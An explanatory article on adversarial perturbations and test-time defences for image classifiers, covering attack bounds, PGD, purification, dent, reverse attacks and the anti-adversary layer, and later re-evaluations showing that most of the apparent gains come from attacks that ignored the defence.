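# Test-time adversarial defences that estimate the attack bound before mitigation

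## Adversarial perturbations and defences that act at test time

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a trained model give the wrong answer. Researchers have studied the problem mostly in image classification. An attacker alters a photograph's pixel values by amounts that a person would hardly notice, and a network that had labelled the photograph correctly then gives it a different label, often with high confidence. Such attacks also work outside the laboratory. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, mentions altered images that made a vision system take stop signs for speed limit signs and made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

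Defenders can train the model differently, or they can add a step that runs each time the model receives an input. Defences that add a step act at test time, which means while the trained model is in use. Some of them first estimate how large the attacker's change could be, then use the estimate to decide how strongly to correct the input.

### The attacker's problem

Let x be a clean input, y its true label and f the model. The loss L is a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the right label. The attacker looks for a perturbation δ that solves

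maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is the perturbation size, which is how far a particular input has moved in some norm, and ε is the attack bound, the largest perturbation size the attacker may use. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, also require x + δ to be a valid image, and count the attack as successful when the model's top-scoring class is no longer y. The perturbation size can be smaller than the attack bound, because an attacker may use less than ε, and it is zero for a clean input.

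Without a bound on the perturbation, the problem would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that the definition assumes small changes do not alter the true class. They concede that norm bounds are a highly limited model of real threats, but defend their use by arguing that a model that fails under a norm bound will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions too.

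Digital images usually store each colour value as an 8-bit whole number from 0 to 255. Researchers rescale these values to between 0 and 1, so one level becomes 1/255. The ℓ∞ norm of a perturbation is the largest change to any single value. Under an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, the attacker may change every red, green and blue value in the image by up to eight levels in either direction, about 3% of the full range. This is the usual bound for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes that most researchers in this area use to test their defences.

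The ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 bound limits the total change but lets the attacker choose how to distribute it. The customary ℓ2 bound for CIFAR-10 is 0.5. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, far over that bound. Conversely, an attacker with an ℓ2 bound of 0.5 could change a single value by half its range, which the ℓ∞ bound of 8/255 forbids. A value of ε can therefore be interpreted only if the norm is stated.

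It was at first unclear why changes of this size should matter. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, pointed to the number of input values. A linear model multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. If the attacker moves each of n values by ε, always in the direction of the sign of its weight, the sum grows by εmn, where m is the average magnitude of a weight. The ℓ∞ size of the perturbation stays at ε however many values there are, while its effect on the output grows with n. For a CIFAR-10 image and a bound of 8/255, the sum shifts by about 96 times the average magnitude of a weight. Random noise of the same ℓ∞ size has much less effect because its contributions tend to cancel.

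### Computing a perturbation: FGSM and PGD

Neural networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough for the same trick to work. The gradient of the loss with respect to the input gives, for each value, the direction that would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes this gradient once and moves every value by the full ε:

x_adv = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x), y))

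Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed images from MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with ε = 0.25, and one network misclassified 89.4% of them.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single large step with many small ones. Against an ℓ∞ bound it runs as follows.

1. Start from a random point within ε of the original image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a small step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
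4. Project the result back into the allowed region: wherever a value has strayed more than ε from its original, return it to the limit, and keep all values between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from the second step for a set number of rounds. The attacker may also restart from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

For an ℓ2 bound the projection shortens the whole perturbation to length ε whenever it has grown too long.

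Taking more gradient steps makes an attack stronger. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) attacked a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist perturbations. It classified 56.1% of images correctly under FGSM, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. They also ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack relying on gradients alone would find perturbations with much higher loss. FGSM was not meant to be a strong test, and Carlini and colleagues advise against using it as the only one.

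### Adversarial training

The standard defence at training time puts the attack inside the training loop. Adversarial training looks for model weights θ that solve

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

The trainer runs PGD on each batch of images and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed versions. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of two levels each, with ε at eight levels. The inner maximisation is undefined without ε, so the trainer must choose the bound before training starts. The bound cannot simply be set very high, because an attacker who may move each pixel value by more than half its range can turn any image a uniform grey. Once training ends, the choice is built into the weights. The networks kept their accuracy against attacks up to the training bound, but the MNIST network, trained at 0.3, lost accuracy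 sharply just beyond it. Adversarial training also reduced accuracy on clean images, with the CIFAR-10 network classifying 87.3% correctly, against 95.2% for the same architecture after ordinary training.

### Static models and test-time defences

An adversarially trained network is a static model, meaning that its weights do not change after training and it classifies each input as received. A test-time defence adds computation around a static model. This computation may not depend on the input, as when the defender applies random transformations to every image. In an adaptive test-time defence it does, usually because the defender solves a small optimisation problem for each input. The conference slides for Croce and colleagues' paper give two potential advantages of adaptive defences. They could treat clean and attacked inputs differently, which would preserve accuracy on clean ones, and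 they could change as the attack changes. However, classification with the nine adaptive defences that Croce and colleagues examined took between 2 and 518 times as long as with the static model alone.

Purification changes the input before classification, in order to remove the perturbation. Many purification defences look like PGD with the roles reversed. Let x′ be the input as the defender receives it. The defender searches for a correction r:

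minimise A(x′ + r) over r, subject to ‖r‖ ≤ ε_d

The static model then classifies x′ + r. The auxiliary loss A needs no class label and uses a network to measure how natural the input looks. It might be the output of a second network trained to distinguish perturbed images from clean ones. The correction budget ε_d is the largest change the defence may make. Other purification methods clean the input with a generative model that has learned what ordinary images look like.

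Model adaptation alters the classifier's own parameters or internal activations. A well-known example is dent, short for defensive entropy minimisation, which Wang, Ju and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Fighting Gradients with Gradients*. If the model assigns probability p_c to class c, the entropy of its prediction is

H = −Σ p_c log p_c

The entropy H is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when the classes share it equally. For each batch of inputs, dent takes gradient steps that lower H. The steps change only the scale and shift parameters of the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale signals inside the network. These parameters are a small part of the network's weights. Optionally, dent also adjusts a blur on the input. The parameters return to their original values before the next batch. Attackers push inputs across the boundaries between classes, and dent is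 meant to counter this after the attack by minimising entropy, which moves predictions away from those boundaries.

Wang and colleagues tested dent with AutoAttack, a standard package of four attacks. At an ℓ∞ bound of 8/255, the stronger version of dent raised the robust accuracy of one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model (the share of inputs it classified correctly under attack) from 59.5% to 82.3%. They stress that dent is not tied to any norm or bound. But its strength depends on the number of steps and the learning rate, and they tuned the update settings beforehand against PGD attacks.

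Most of dent's gain disappeared under a different attack. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks Learned by Transduction*, ran PGD on the static model with a loss designed to produce confident wrong answers, then gave the resulting images to dent. On 1,000 sampled images, with the same base model, dent's robust accuracy was 80.1% when they repeated the original style of test and 58.4% under their PGD attack, compared with 57.3% for the static model alone. Across seven base models, the largest improvement under their attack was 2.4 points, and dent slightly reduced robust accuracy for one model. Chen and colleagues also report that an attacker who can collect many inputs and choose the order in which dent receives them can break it completely.

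### What the attacker knows

The two figures for dent, 80.1% and 58.4%, are both robust accuracies at the same bound. Robust accuracy is meaningful only relative to a stated attack. Any attack may miss a perturbation that would have worked, so the measured figure is an upper limit on the true robust accuracy.

The success of an attack depends heavily on the attacker's access to the model. A black-box attacker has no access to the weights but may be able to submit inputs and observe the class probabilities or only the final label. A transfer attacker doesn't need these queries, because they compute the perturbation on another model and apply it to the target. This often works even when the two models have different architectures. A white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients directly. Mądry and colleagues tested their CIFAR-10 network against the same seven-step PGD attack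 at three levels of access. Accuracy was 86.0% when they computed the perturbations on an ordinarily trained copy, 64.2% when they used a separate adversarially trained copy, and 50.0% when they used the network itself.

Test-time defences complicate the white-box case, since an attacker may know everything about the static model but nothing about the procedure around it. A defence-aware attacker knows both, including any estimator the defence contains, and designs the attack around them. (Many papers call this an adaptive attack, which is easily confused with an adaptive defence.) Carlini and colleagues hold that evaluations should assume this attacker, following Kerckhoffs' principle that a defender cannot expect to keep the method secret. The defender may keep a small, easily replaced secret, such as random numbers drawn afresh for each input.

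A defence can be hard to attack even when the attacker knows how it works, because PGD needs gradients and a purification procedure may not provide useful ones. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) brought together two techniques for attacking such defences.

Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) lets an attacker estimate gradients through defence steps that are hard to differentiate. The attacker runs the full defence forwards, but replaces each such step with a simple function that behaves similarly when computing the gradient. Purification returns an image close to the one it received, so the attacker can often compute the gradient as if purification had changed nothing.

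Expectation over transformation (EOT) is a method for attacking randomised defences. A gradient from one run of the defence may not work well against the next run, so the attacker averages the gradients from many runs on the same input.

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven appeared robust because attackers could not use their gradients. Using these two techniques and a third, which rewrites the attack to avoid differentiating through long optimisation loops, they defeated six of the seven completely and one partially.

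An attacker knows ε, and a trainer chooses a value for it and builds it into the weights. A defender at test time receives only x′, so they do not know ε and cannot find δ by subtracting the original image. Purification still needs a value for ε_d, and dent needs a number of steps. A correction that is too weak leaves the perturbation in place, one that is too strong can erase details the classifier relies on, and a clean image needs no correction. The defender therefore needs a way to choose the correction strength for an input without knowing ε.

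## What a defence can know about the size of an attack

A defender who wants to match the correction to the attack must first decide which size to estimate. Four quantities are easy to confuse because all are lengths in the same norm and some authors use ε for more than one. A classifier with only two input values is enough to show how they differ.

### Four quantities in a two-dimensional example

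The classifier computes the score 2x₁ − x₂ and assigns the positive class when the score is above zero and the negative class when it is below. The clean input (0.3, 0.4) belongs to the positive class and has a score of 0.2. All sizes in this example are measured in the ℓ∞ norm.

An input's distance to the decision boundary is the size of the smallest change that brings it to where the label flips. If each value may move by at most t, the most damaging change lowers x₁ by t and raises x₂ by t, which lowers the score by 3t. The score reaches zero at t = 0.2/3, so the clean input lies about 0.067 from the boundary.

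Suppose the attack bound ε is 0.1. This is more than 0.067, so an attack can succeed. An attacker who uses the whole allowance moves the input to (0.2, 0.5), where the score is −0.1 and the classifier gives the wrong answer.

The perturbation size here is also 0.1, but an attacker under the same bound could have stopped at (0.23, 0.47). The score at that point is −0.01, which is enough to change the label, and the perturbation size is only 0.07.

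The defender receives (0.2, 0.5) and has to choose a correction budget. A correction of 0.05 in the right direction, raising x₁ and lowering x₂, gives (0.25, 0.45) and a score of 0.05, which restores the correct label. A correction of 0.02 gives a score of −0.04 and leaves the label wrong. Any correction above 0.033, the distance from the received input to the boundary, works. The defender can therefore repair the label without undoing the whole perturbation. If the defender knew ε, a correction of size ε in the right direction would repair every attack that the bound allows on this classifier, which is the main reason to estimate ε.

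| Quantity | Value in the example | Can the defender observe it? |
|---|---|---|
| Attack bound ε | 0.1 | No, it is a limit on the attacker |
| Perturbation size | 0.1 | No, this would take the clean input |
| Correction budget | 0.05 or 0.02 | Yes, the defender chooses it |
| Distance to the boundary from the clean input | 0.067 | No, this would take the clean input |
| Distance to the boundary from the received input | 0.033 | Yes, at least approximately |

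### What "largest feasible perturbation" could mean

Whether the perturbation size equals ε depends on the attack. *AttackBench* (2024), a comparison of gradient-based attacks, divides them into two families. Fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM and PGD, raise the loss as far as they can within ε, and minimum-norm attacks search for the closest input that the model gets wrong. According to *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022), fixed-budget attacks typically end on the surface of the allowed region, where the perturbation size equals ε, while minimum-norm attacks usually end inside it.

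Some of the confusion between the attack bound and the perturbation size comes from notation. *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) defines ε as the distance between an image and its attacked version, which is the perturbation size. Under PGD this distance is the same for every image, so it coincides with the bound, but it varies from image to image when an attack seeks the smallest successful change.

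The phrase "largest feasible perturbation" is ambiguous for similar reasons. In optimisation, a feasible point is one that satisfies the constraints, so the phrase strictly means a perturbation of size ε. It could also mean the largest change that doesn't flip the model's label, which is the distance to the boundary (0.067 for the clean input in the example). Or it could mean the largest change that leaves the true class intact, which depends on the objects in the picture and not on the classifier or attacker. Only the strict meaning refers to the attacker's limit, which a defender cannot measure.

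### Measuring the distance to the boundary

For a linear classifier, the distance from an input to the decision boundary can be calculated with one division, but neural networks have no such formula. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026), which combines minimum-norm attacks to evaluate robustness, notes that solvers work iteratively and return only an upper bound on the true distance, because a closer misclassified point may exist. A defender can run the same kind of search from the received input, using the model's predicted label in place of the unknown true one.

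*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes a detector that works roughly this way. It counts the steps an attack needs to change the model's answer and flags the input if the count is above a threshold. A second test flags inputs whose class probabilities change too much under random noise.

This distance is a poor guide to the perturbation size. If the attacker in the example makes a perturbation of size s in the most damaging direction, the received input lies |0.2 − 3s|/3 from the boundary. As s grows, the distance shrinks to zero at s = 0.067 and then increases on the other side. At s = 0.133 the input is as far from the boundary as it was before the attack. A minimum-norm attacker leaves the input just past the boundary, whatever the size of the perturbation.

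### Why one input does not reveal ε

Suppose the defender receives (0.2, 0.5), a clean input from the negative class that the classifier labels correctly. It has the same two values as the attacked input, so any calculation on them gives the same result. The correction of 0.05 that repaired the attacked input would now cause an error.

Even a defender who knew that an attack had produced the input (0.2, 0.5) could not work out the attack's size. The original might have been (0.3, 0.4), moved by 0.1; (0.24, 0.46), moved by 0.04; or (0.35, 0.35), moved by 0.15. All three originals are in the positive class.

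The same difficulty arises with images. In *Reverse Engineering ℓp attacks*, Thaker, Giampouras and Vidal (2022) observe that many pairs of clean signal and perturbation could produce the same attacked signal, so recovering the pair might seem impossible in principle. In *Online Adversarial Purification Based on Self-Supervised Learning*, Shi, Holtz and Mishne (2021) also call recovering the clean image underdetermined, and they use separate symbols for the attack bound and the correction budget.

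Even if the defender recovered the perturbation δ exactly, its size would give only a lower limit on the attack bound ε. A perturbation of size 0.07 would show that ε is at least 0.07, but an attacker with ε = 0.1 could have produced the same perturbation by stopping early.

This problem can be easy to miss in research papers, because the same people usually run the attack and the defence and so know ε. *Adversarial Attacks, Regression, and Numerical Stability Regularization* (2018) remarks that most earlier work implicitly assumed a defender who knows ε, and keeps the assumption for comparability. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Example Defense via Perturbation Grading Strategy*, say it is unrealistic to assume that the perturbation level is known for a deployed model. The assumption persists in the experiments for *PurSAMERE* (2026), a purification method, where the correction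 budget is two to three times the attacker's ℓ2 budget.

### Assumptions that narrow the possibilities

A defender can make progress by assuming something about natural data, the attack, or both. One assumption is that the classes lie far apart. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) reports the distances between classes in four image datasets. In the CIFAR-10 training set, the two closest images with different labels are 0.212 apart in the ℓ∞ norm, or about 54 of the 255 pixel levels, while the usual attack bound is 0.031. If all natural images kept this distance, an attacked image could lie within 0.031 of natural images from only one class, and that class would be its correct label.

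Yang and colleagues proved that when such a gap separates the classes, a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class is correct under every perturbation up to half the gap. This classifier does not need an estimate of ε, but it does need the distance from the input to the full set of possible images in each class, which no defender has. They caution that they measured finite datasets, not the underlying distributions. For SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, they had to exclude three duplicate or very noisy training images to obtain a gap of 0.094.

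Knowing the gap between the classes determines the label only if the defender already has a sufficiently low limit on ε from another source. In the two-dimensional example, suppose that natural inputs never score between −0.2 and 0.2. The gap between the classes is then 0.133, and half of it is 0.067. The received input (0.2, 0.5) scores −0.1, so it cannot be clean. The nearest possible negative input is 0.033 away, and the nearest possible positive input is 0.1 away. A defender who assumed that ε was below 0.067 would wrongly conclude that the original input was negative, because the attacker had ε = 0.1.

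Thaker and colleagues recover more by making stronger assumptions. They assume that a clean signal is a combination of training examples from one class, and that a perturbation is a combination of attacks of one type, computed beforehand on training examples. They then look for a clean signal and a perturbation that add up to the received signal and draw on as few classes and attack types as possible. They derive geometric conditions under which this procedure finds the clean signal and the type of attack (ℓ1, ℓ2 or ℓ∞). Subtracting the clean signal from the received signal would then give the perturbation, and so its size.

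In the example, a defender might know that positive inputs are always multiples of (0.3, 0.4) and that attacks on them are always multiples of (−0.1, 0.1). The point (0.2, 0.5) then splits only one way, into (0.3, 0.4) and a perturbation of size 0.1. The split is unique only because the defender has also assumed the input's class. Thaker and colleagues concede that their model of clean signals might seem a strong assumption that many datasets violate. They tested it on handwritten digits and faces. A follow-up, *A Linearly Convergent GAN Inversion-based Algorithm for Reverse Engineering of Deceptions* (2023), looks for a less restrictive model that keeps the recovery guarantees.

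A defence can also assume that the attack comes from a known list. Nicholson and Emanuele (2023), in *Reverse engineering adversarial attacks with fingerprints from adversarial examples*, attacked photographs from ten classes with five algorithms. Four of the algorithms had a bound, and the researchers ran each of these at four bounds. They trained a network to sort the results into the 17 combinations of algorithm and bound.

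Given the true perturbations, the network chose the right combination 99.4% of the time. This result has little bearing on a real defender, since anyone who has δ can measure its size directly. Nicholson and Emanuele therefore also estimated each perturbation by compressing the attacked image as a JPEG and subtracting the compressed version from the image. With these estimates the network was right about 85% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing. The attack bound can thus leave recognisable traces in a single image. However, the network's 17 possible answers included neither "clean" nor any other value of ε. The attacks also targeted an undefended model and were not designed to disguise their traces.

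### Where the two-stage description comes from

*Test-time Adversarial Detection and Robustness for Localizing Humans Using Ultra Wide Band*, by Kolli, Mirza and colleagues (2023), is the source of the description of test-time defences as first finding the attack bound and then correcting for it. The paper is about keyless car entry, in which a neural network uses radio signals to locate the person with the key. Kolli and colleagues write that, unlike two earlier test-time defences, they do not "search for the bound of attack and then try to mitigate it".

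The two defences come from *Adversarial Attacks are Reversible with Natural Supervision* (Mao, Chiquier and colleagues, 2021) and *Combating Adversaries with Anti-Adversaries* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2021). Neither estimates ε. Mao and colleagues take ε as given and set their correction budget to twice its value, while Alfarra and colleagues take a fixed number of steps of fixed length. Both methods search for a correction to the input. Kolli and colleagues may have confused this with a search for the bound, since elsewhere they describe Mao and colleagues' method as finding a "minimum reverse vector".

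### Four ways to settle the strength of a correction

Purification and model adaptation differ in what the defender alters. Defences also fall into four groups according to how the defender sets the strength of the correction, and these groups cut across the division between purification and adaptation.

Defences in the first group fix the budget before any input arrives. They include those of Mao and colleagues and Alfarra and colleagues, as well as dent, although dent alters the model. The choice of budget may be based on an assumed ε or on earlier experiments.

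Other defenders search for the budget on each input. Shi and colleagues try a range of budgets and keep the smallest one that minimises an auxiliary loss. They use this budget as a stand-in for the unknown attack bound, so the description "estimate, then mitigate" fits their method far better than it fits the two defences that Kolli and colleagues describe that way.

A defender can also choose a treatment by measuring how disturbed the input looks. Zhu and colleagues estimate the noise level in an image to choose between a mild and a strong treatment. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) applies the idea to diffusion purifiers, which add random noise to an image and then remove it with a generative model. The method sets the amount of added noise, and so the strength of the correction, separately for each image. Both defences estimate visible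 disturbance, which need not equal ε in any norm.

Estimating does not always help. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested diffusion purifiers in front of an AI agent that chooses products from web-shop pages. The attackers knew the agent's model but not the defence. Among settings with similar accuracy on clean pages, those that estimated noise levels and locations from the input were no more robust than those that used a single fixed noise level.

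In the last group, the defender decides only whether an attack has taken place. Kolli and colleagues' own method flags suspicious signals and clips them. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses a similar detector for sound recordings and purifies those it flags. Such detectors can spare clean inputs an unnecessary correction, but they do not estimate how strong the correction should be.

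## Corrections whose size is fixed in advance

The reverse attack of Mao and colleagues and the anti-adversary layer of Alfarra and colleagues are among the defences that fix their correction strength in advance, though Kolli and colleagues described these two as searching for the attack bound.

### Reversing an attack with a contrastive loss

A perturbation computed to fool a classifier also disturbs other things that a network can calculate from the image. Mao and colleagues use this side effect as a guide, because the defender can measure it without knowing the label. Their auxiliary loss comes from contrastive learning, a training method in which a network learns to give similar feature vectors to different views of one image and dissimilar vectors to views of different images. If z_i and z_j are the feature vectors of two views of the same image, the loss is

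A(x) = −average over pairs (i, j) of log [ exp(cos(z_i, z_j)/τ) / Σ_k exp(cos(z_i, z_k)/τ) ]

Here cos is the cosine similarity, τ is a constant (0.2 in training), and the sum over k includes views of other images. The loss is low when the views of an image resemble one another more than they resemble views of other images.

Before deployment, the defender trains a small two-layer network on clean images to turn the classifier's features from just before the final layer into the vectors z.

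1. Add a little random noise to the received image.
2. Compute the contrastive loss on four randomly cropped and recoloured views of the image, with views of other images for comparison.
3. Move the image a small step in the direction that lowers the loss.
4. Project the result back into a ball of radius ε_v around the received image, as PGD does with ε.
5. Repeat from the second step until the image has moved 40 times, then pass it to the classifier.

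Mao and colleagues set the correction budget, the radius ε_v, to twice the attack bound ε. If ε is 8/255, the correction can change each pixel value by up to 16/255. A deployed defender would have to guess ε.

In the two-dimensional example, ε was 0.1, so the budget would be 0.2. This is more than enough for the attacked input (0.2, 0.5), which needs a correction of only 0.033 in the right direction. But the clean input (0.3, 0.4) is 0.067 from the boundary, so a correction of 0.2 in the wrong direction would give it the wrong label. With a budget of 2ε, the defence can cause any error that the attacker could have caused, so the safety of clean inputs depends on whether the auxiliary loss gives the right direction.

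Mao and colleagues measured how far the network's features for an attacked image lay from its features for the clean original. Their "reverse attack" shortened this distance by about 10% on average, so it can correct the label without retracing the attacker's steps or undoing much of the damage to the features.

Since the defender does not know which images are clean, the method corrects all of them. Mao and colleagues plot results for a range of budgets on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and SVHN. Clean accuracy tends to fall as ε_v grows, which they describe as a trade-off with robust accuracy. The drop can be large for a network without adversarial training. When Ma, Fu and colleagues (2025) applied the method to such a network on CIFAR-10 in *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense*, clean accuracy fell from 92.3% to 74.9%. Robust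 accuracy under the most damaging of their five attacks rose from zero to 16.0%. Mao and colleagues had reported 34.4% for a network of the same type.

Mao and colleagues' main results use adversarially trained networks, which are much more robust to begin with. For the best of these on CIFAR-10, the defence raised robust accuracy from 60.9% to 63.8% under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a perturbation by numerical optimisation, and from 60.2% to 67.8% under AutoAttack. They computed both attacks on the static model, then applied the defence to the resulting images.

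### Must a defence-aware attacker compromise?

Mao and colleagues argue that knowing about the defence does not help the attacker. To get past the correction, they reason, the attacker must produce an image whose contrastive loss is already as low as a clean image's, so that the defender's search finds nothing to improve. The attacker then has two goals to meet with one limited perturbation:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) − λA(x + δ) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

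The weight λ determines how much the attacker prioritises keeping the contrastive loss low. At λ = 0, the attack is the ordinary one on the static model. The figures below are robust accuracies for the same adversarially trained network under 50 steps of the attack.

| λ | Static model | With the reverse attack |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62.3% | 64.6% |
| 1 | 65.4% | 66.7% |
| 4 | 70.6% | 70.6% |
| 10 | 74.4% | 73.2% |

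At λ = 4 the defence no longer helps, and at λ = 10 it does harm. But the attack is then so weak that the static model alone classifies many more images correctly. The attacker does best by ignoring the defence, with λ = 0. Mao and colleagues call this a "lose-lose situation for the attacker", and they used the ordinary attack for the rest of their experiments. They reached the same conclusion when they ran the attack for 500 steps on another network.

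An attack can succeed despite a high contrastive loss if the image still gets the wrong label after 40 correction steps. The defence's weak point is its assumption that the attacker must also keep this loss low, so that the correction has nothing to do. The attacker can drop that goal and directly target the output of the whole procedure.

Croce and colleagues attacked the full defence as part of a wider re-evaluation of test-time defences. They ran the defence on each candidate image, used BPDA to approximate the gradient through the 40 steps, and averaged over 16 random runs with EOT. Robust accuracy was 58.4%, against 59.4% for the static model. When they computed the attack on the static model alone, as Mao and colleagues had done, they obtained 63.9%, almost exactly the published 63.83%, so the apparent gain arose because the original attack did not account for the defence.

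Croce and colleagues processed images in batches of 50 instead of 512 to fit the defence on one graphics processor. This may have weakened the defence, although their transfer results still matched the original ones. The published code also takes its comparison images from the same batch, so the attacker could alter those too. To check whether this gave the attacker an unfair advantage, they wrote a version that hid the comparison images from the attacker, but it did not improve on the static model even under a transfer attack. However, BPDA only approximates the gradient, so a more exact attack might push robust accuracy below 58.4%.

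A simpler explanation for the larger gain under AutoAttack is that most of the images that reached the defence were clean. By default, AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails to find a successful perturbation, and it failed on about 60% of images against the static model.

Mao and colleagues also prove a theorem in support of the method. They assume that the correct answer to the contrastive task, which views come from the same image, carries information about the class that the attacked image lacks. From this they derive a higher upper bound on accuracy, which allows better accuracy but does not guarantee it. The assumption is also doubtful, because the defender knows which views come from the same image whatever its class.

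### The anti-adversary layer

Alfarra and colleagues need no auxiliary network, because they use the classifier's own prediction as the guide. Their anti-adversary layer sits in front of the static model f. The static model first predicts a label ŷ for the received image x′. Starting from r = 0, the layer then takes two steps of the form

r ← r − 0.15 · sign(∇ᵣ L(f(x′ + r), ŷ))

and the static model classifies x′ + r. Each step is an FGSM step with the sign reversed and ŷ in place of the true label. It makes the model more confident in the answer it has already given.

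The two steps together can change a pixel value by 0.3, or about 76 levels, while the attacker in the standard test may change it by at most eight. Unlike the reverse attack, the layer does not project the correction back into a ball. The step length of 0.15 does not depend on ε, though Alfarra and colleagues used 0.01 for ordinarily trained networks in black-box tests. On one adversarially trained network, they tried lengths from 8/255 to 0.3 and measured gains of at least ten points at every length.

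With the standard setting, robust accuracy on that network rose from 60.5% to 79.2% under AutoAttack, and clean accuracy stayed at 88.25%. The gains were larger for an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network under NES, a black-box attack that estimates gradients from the model's outputs. After 10,000 queries per image, the network classified 4.8% of images correctly without the layer and 72.7% with it.

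### What the SimBA theorem assumes

Alfarra and colleagues support these results with a theorem about SimBA, a simple black-box attack. In each round SimBA picks one input value at random, tries raising and lowering it by a step s, and keeps the version with the highest loss. They assume that the layer responds with a single step of length (1 − c)s along the same direction, where c is less than 1.

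If c is zero or negative, the layer's step is at least as long as the attacker's, and the attack makes no progress. If c lies between 0 and 1, the attacker advances by only cs in each round. The number of queries the attack needs then grows by the factor

G(c) = (ρ/n − βs/2) / [c(ρ/n − βcs/2)] > 1

In this formula, n is the number of input values, β is the limit on how quickly the gradient of the loss can change, and ρ is the size the gradient must shrink to before the attack counts as finished. When s is very small, G(c) is close to 1/c, so a layer that cancels half of every step roughly doubles the attacker's work.

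The theorem requires a smooth loss with an upper limit, and a step s below ρ/(nβ). It places no bound on the total perturbation. The version in the appendix also requires the loss to be locally monotone, meaning that if a small step in one direction raises the loss, a small step in the opposite direction lowers it. The proof assumes that the original input is correctly classified. A similar theorem covers a white-box attacker who follows the gradient.

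These results have little bearing on real attacks. The formula gives a number of queries sufficient to make the gradient small, not the number needed to change the label. The proof also requires the layer to step along whichever direction the attacker has just picked. It subtracts the layer's step from the attacker's running image in every round, as though the corrections accumulated there, but a real attacker keeps their own copy of the image, and the layer restarts from r = 0 at each query.

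### Why the decision boundary stays where it is

The two-dimensional classifier shows the main problem with the layer. The classifier's score is 2x₁ − x₂, and positive scores mean the positive class. The attacked input (0.2, 0.5) scores −0.1, so the classifier wrongly predicts the negative class. The layer uses this prediction to choose the direction of its correction, so it lowers x₁ and raises x₂ by 0.15 each, twice. The resulting input, (−0.1, 0.8), scores −1.0, so the prediction is still wrong and has higher confidence.

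The clean input (0.3, 0.4) moves the other way, to (0.6, 0.1), and its score rises from 0.2 to 1.1. In general, the layer adds 0.9 to every positive score and subtracts 0.9 from every negative one. No score changes sign, so every input gets the same label as it would without the layer, and any perturbation that fools the static model also fools the defended one.

The defence does change the scores an attacker sees. Inputs just on the positive and negative sides of the boundary score about 0.9 and −0.9, so the classifier looks confident right up to where the label flips. Croce and colleagues explain that in a deep network, high confidence almost everywhere flattens the loss and causes numerical problems for PGD and for black-box attacks that rely on class probabilities. They attribute all of the measured improvement to this effect.

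A neural network is not linear, and a long step can occasionally change its prediction. Croce and colleagues attributed these cases to numerical inaccuracy and found that they were rare and disappeared with shorter steps. Such cases may explain the small losses in clean accuracy that Alfarra and colleagues report for some networks, the largest of which was a drop from 59.4% to 58.4% on CIFAR-100.

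If the layer does not move the decision boundary, an attack that uses only the predicted label should work equally well with and without it. Croce and colleagues tested this with RayS, a black-box attack that uses only the label, with 10,000 queries. Robust accuracy was 66.6% both with and without the layer. An attack computed on the static model and transferred to the defended one reduced robust accuracy to 63.7% on both.

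### The case for judging by black-box attacks

Alfarra and colleagues acknowledged that perturbations that fool the static model also fool the defended one. They concluded that the layer's worst case is no worse than the static model's, and argued that the worst case should not be the only test. Commercial services often let customers submit inputs and see predictions without disclosing the model, so an attacker with full knowledge of the defence is the least realistic threat to them. If two classifiers are equally robust in the worst case, the one that better resists black-box attacks is more useful.

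This is a fair reason to report black-box results, but RayS is also a black-box attack, and it needs less information than the black-box attacks the layer resists. Alfarra and colleagues tried two label-only attacks on 100 images. Under one of them, robust accuracy was 86.0% both with and without the layer, close to the clean accuracy of 88.0%. Croce and colleagues suspect that this attack was set up incorrectly or stopped too early.

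The layer therefore helps only against attackers who rely on class probabilities and have no similar model from which to transfer an attack. A service could deny these attackers the same information without extra computation by returning only labels.

### Hedge defence and AID-purifier

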